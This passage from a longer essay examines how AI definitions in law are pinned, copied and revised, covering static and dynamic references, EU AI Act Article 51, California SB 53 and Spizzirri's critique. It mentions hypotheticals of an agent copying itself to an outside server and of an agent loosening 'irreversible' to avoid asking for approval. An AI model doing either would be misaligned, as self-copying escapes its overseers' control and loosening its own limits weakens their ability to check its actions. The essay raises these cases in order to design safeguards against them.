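When US federal agencies incorporate an outside publication into their regulations, they must use a static reference, which is the same as pinning the version. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits the incorporation to the approved edition and excludes future revisions. According to the eCFR, the Code's online version, the agency must state the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. To change the approved publication, an agency must publish a notice of the change, according to Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

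The Code exists in both forms. According to a notice on eCFR's *When will the Director approve a publication?*, the online version is continuously updated and isn't an official legal edition. A citation to it therefore needs a date, as does a citation to a hosted model whose name can refer to different configurations.

Gorsuch noted that a statute may also refer to an outside source of law and warn readers that they must follow its later amendments, though he found no such dynamic reference in the Arbitration Act.

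Suppose a regulation requires AI companies to report "serious incidents" as a private standard defines them. Two years later, the standards body publishes a new edition that adds cases in which an agent copies itself to an outside server and drops near misses. Under a static reference, companies must keep reporting near misses but don't have to report self-copying until the regulator adopts the new edition. Under a dynamic reference, both changes take effect at once. The regulation covers self-copying sooner, but the standards body, whose committees may include employees of the regulated companies, has also ended a legal duty that no regulator chose to end. The finance team made a similar change on a smaller scale when it narrowed "irreversible" by raising the limit for a reasonable cost.

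### Definitions copied from law to law

Legislators often copy an existing definition into a new law instead of referring to it. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, traces nearly every definition of AI in existing or proposed law to one of four sources: a 2018 US defence act, a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a 2019 US bill called the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and the "general-purpose AI" provisions of the EU's AI Act.

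Drafters reuse existing definitions whole, alter them slightly or combine them, even when the new law has a very different goal. They can rarely tell what the original drafters assumed. They may also omit related terms, such as "developer" or "high-risk system", that limited what the original definition covered.

The definition in the defence act illustrates the risk. Its five alternative descriptions together cover nearly any intelligent system. Its drafters wanted a common vocabulary for the Defense Department and a basis for funding research, and a broad definition does little harm for those purposes. In a law that imposes duties on developers, the same words could cover much ordinary software. Cavello and colleagues report that other laws adopt this definition unchanged more often than any other.

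A copied definition also stays the same when the original changes. The OECD revised its definition after the release of ChatGPT, and Colorado's AI Act drew on the revised text, while the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had built on the earlier one. Readers therefore need to know which version of "the OECD definition" a law uses. The Algorithmic Accountability Act needed no such revision because it defines systems by the decisions they affect, not by how they work. This supports the earlier argument for tying a definition to a rule's purpose, although Congress never passed the bill, so no court has had to apply it.

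### Powers to update AI definitions

Some AI laws include a procedure for revising their terms. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The meaning of this threshold is fixed, but the kind of model it covers depends on the technology. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 2024 would take about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026, and a model with that capability could fall well below the threshold.

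Article 51 of the Act therefore requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The threshold is predictable but can miss some models, so the Commission can also designate an individual model below it if its capabilities are equivalent.

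California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, gives officials less power. It defines a "frontier model" partly by a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could verify this. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass as an amendment. It is too early to know whether either procedure can keep up with the technology.

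The US Congress can still leave such updates to federal agencies by expressly authorising an agency to define a particular term. The Supreme Court recognised this in its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Cavello and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the decision that Congress can no longer leave these updates to agencies. A statute that needs a flexible definition should therefore state who may change it.

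The arrangements differ mainly in who makes the change and what has to happen first:

| Arrangement | Who changes what the term covers | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Static reference | The agency that adopted the standard | The agency adopts a new edition and publishes a notice |
| Dynamic reference | Whoever edits the standard | Nothing beyond the edit |
| Article 51 of the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Parliament and the Council have a chance to object |
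| SB 53 | The California legislature | The legislature passes an amendment |
| A deliberately open term, such as "restraint of trade" | The courts | Someone brings a case |

### Whether versioned revision answers Spizzirri

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri calls regular updating an improvement but not a solution. He describes it as "periodic re-closure", which replaces "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", since the system still works towards a fixed target between updates. He thinks more frequent updates wouldn't be enough either, because they change a specification's content but not its underlying concepts. He wants systems whose values and concepts form and keep changing through interaction with people.

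Versioning can answer the complaint about concepts when definitions are written down. Version 2 of a policy can split "transparency" into clear explanation and faithful explanation and require both, in which case people have changed the concepts openly. Spizzirri could reply that the AI system hasn't revised anything itself, but in a safety rule that is an advantage. An agent that could revise "irreversible" based on its own experience might ask for approval less often because asking slows it down. Its users might also push it that way, as CodeBot's users did when they taught it to refuse less.

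Spizzirri acknowledges that values formed in this way might diverge from human ones or be manipulated, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. The rules for overseeing such a system would also be a specification, which could itself become closed. He writes that open specification may be incoherent if nobody can solve that problem. His strongest reason for preferring it is that people can observe a developing system and intervene, as they do with children. But people can also observe how a fixed definition performs and revise it, so this reason doesn't clearly favour his proposal.

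He is right that the interval between versions matters. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and the definition of "irreversible" doesn't settle two of them. If the company revises the definition every three months, the grader will decide about 180 such cases on its own before the next version. The definition's owner could instead rule on each unsettled case within a day. This works only if the grader flags those cases, because the owner never sees an action that the grader confidently labels reversible.

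Versioning also records who changed a definition, but it does not settle who should be allowed to change it. In Oliveira's case, the company that stood to gain from the narrower meaning had to persuade a court. An AI developer usually writes, interprets and revises its own definitions, and most of the changes that *Silent Revision* traced in existing commitments loosened them. A developer required to explain each revision would still decide whether to make it.

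One possible safeguard is to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. The owner of "irreversible" could add a type of action immediately, but would need the agreement of someone outside the team to remove one. While a justified removal waits for that agreement, people would have to approve some actions unnecessarily. The company would also have to judge each edit by its effect on the rule, because widening "irreversible" sends more actions to a person for approval, while widening "reasonable cost" sends fewer.
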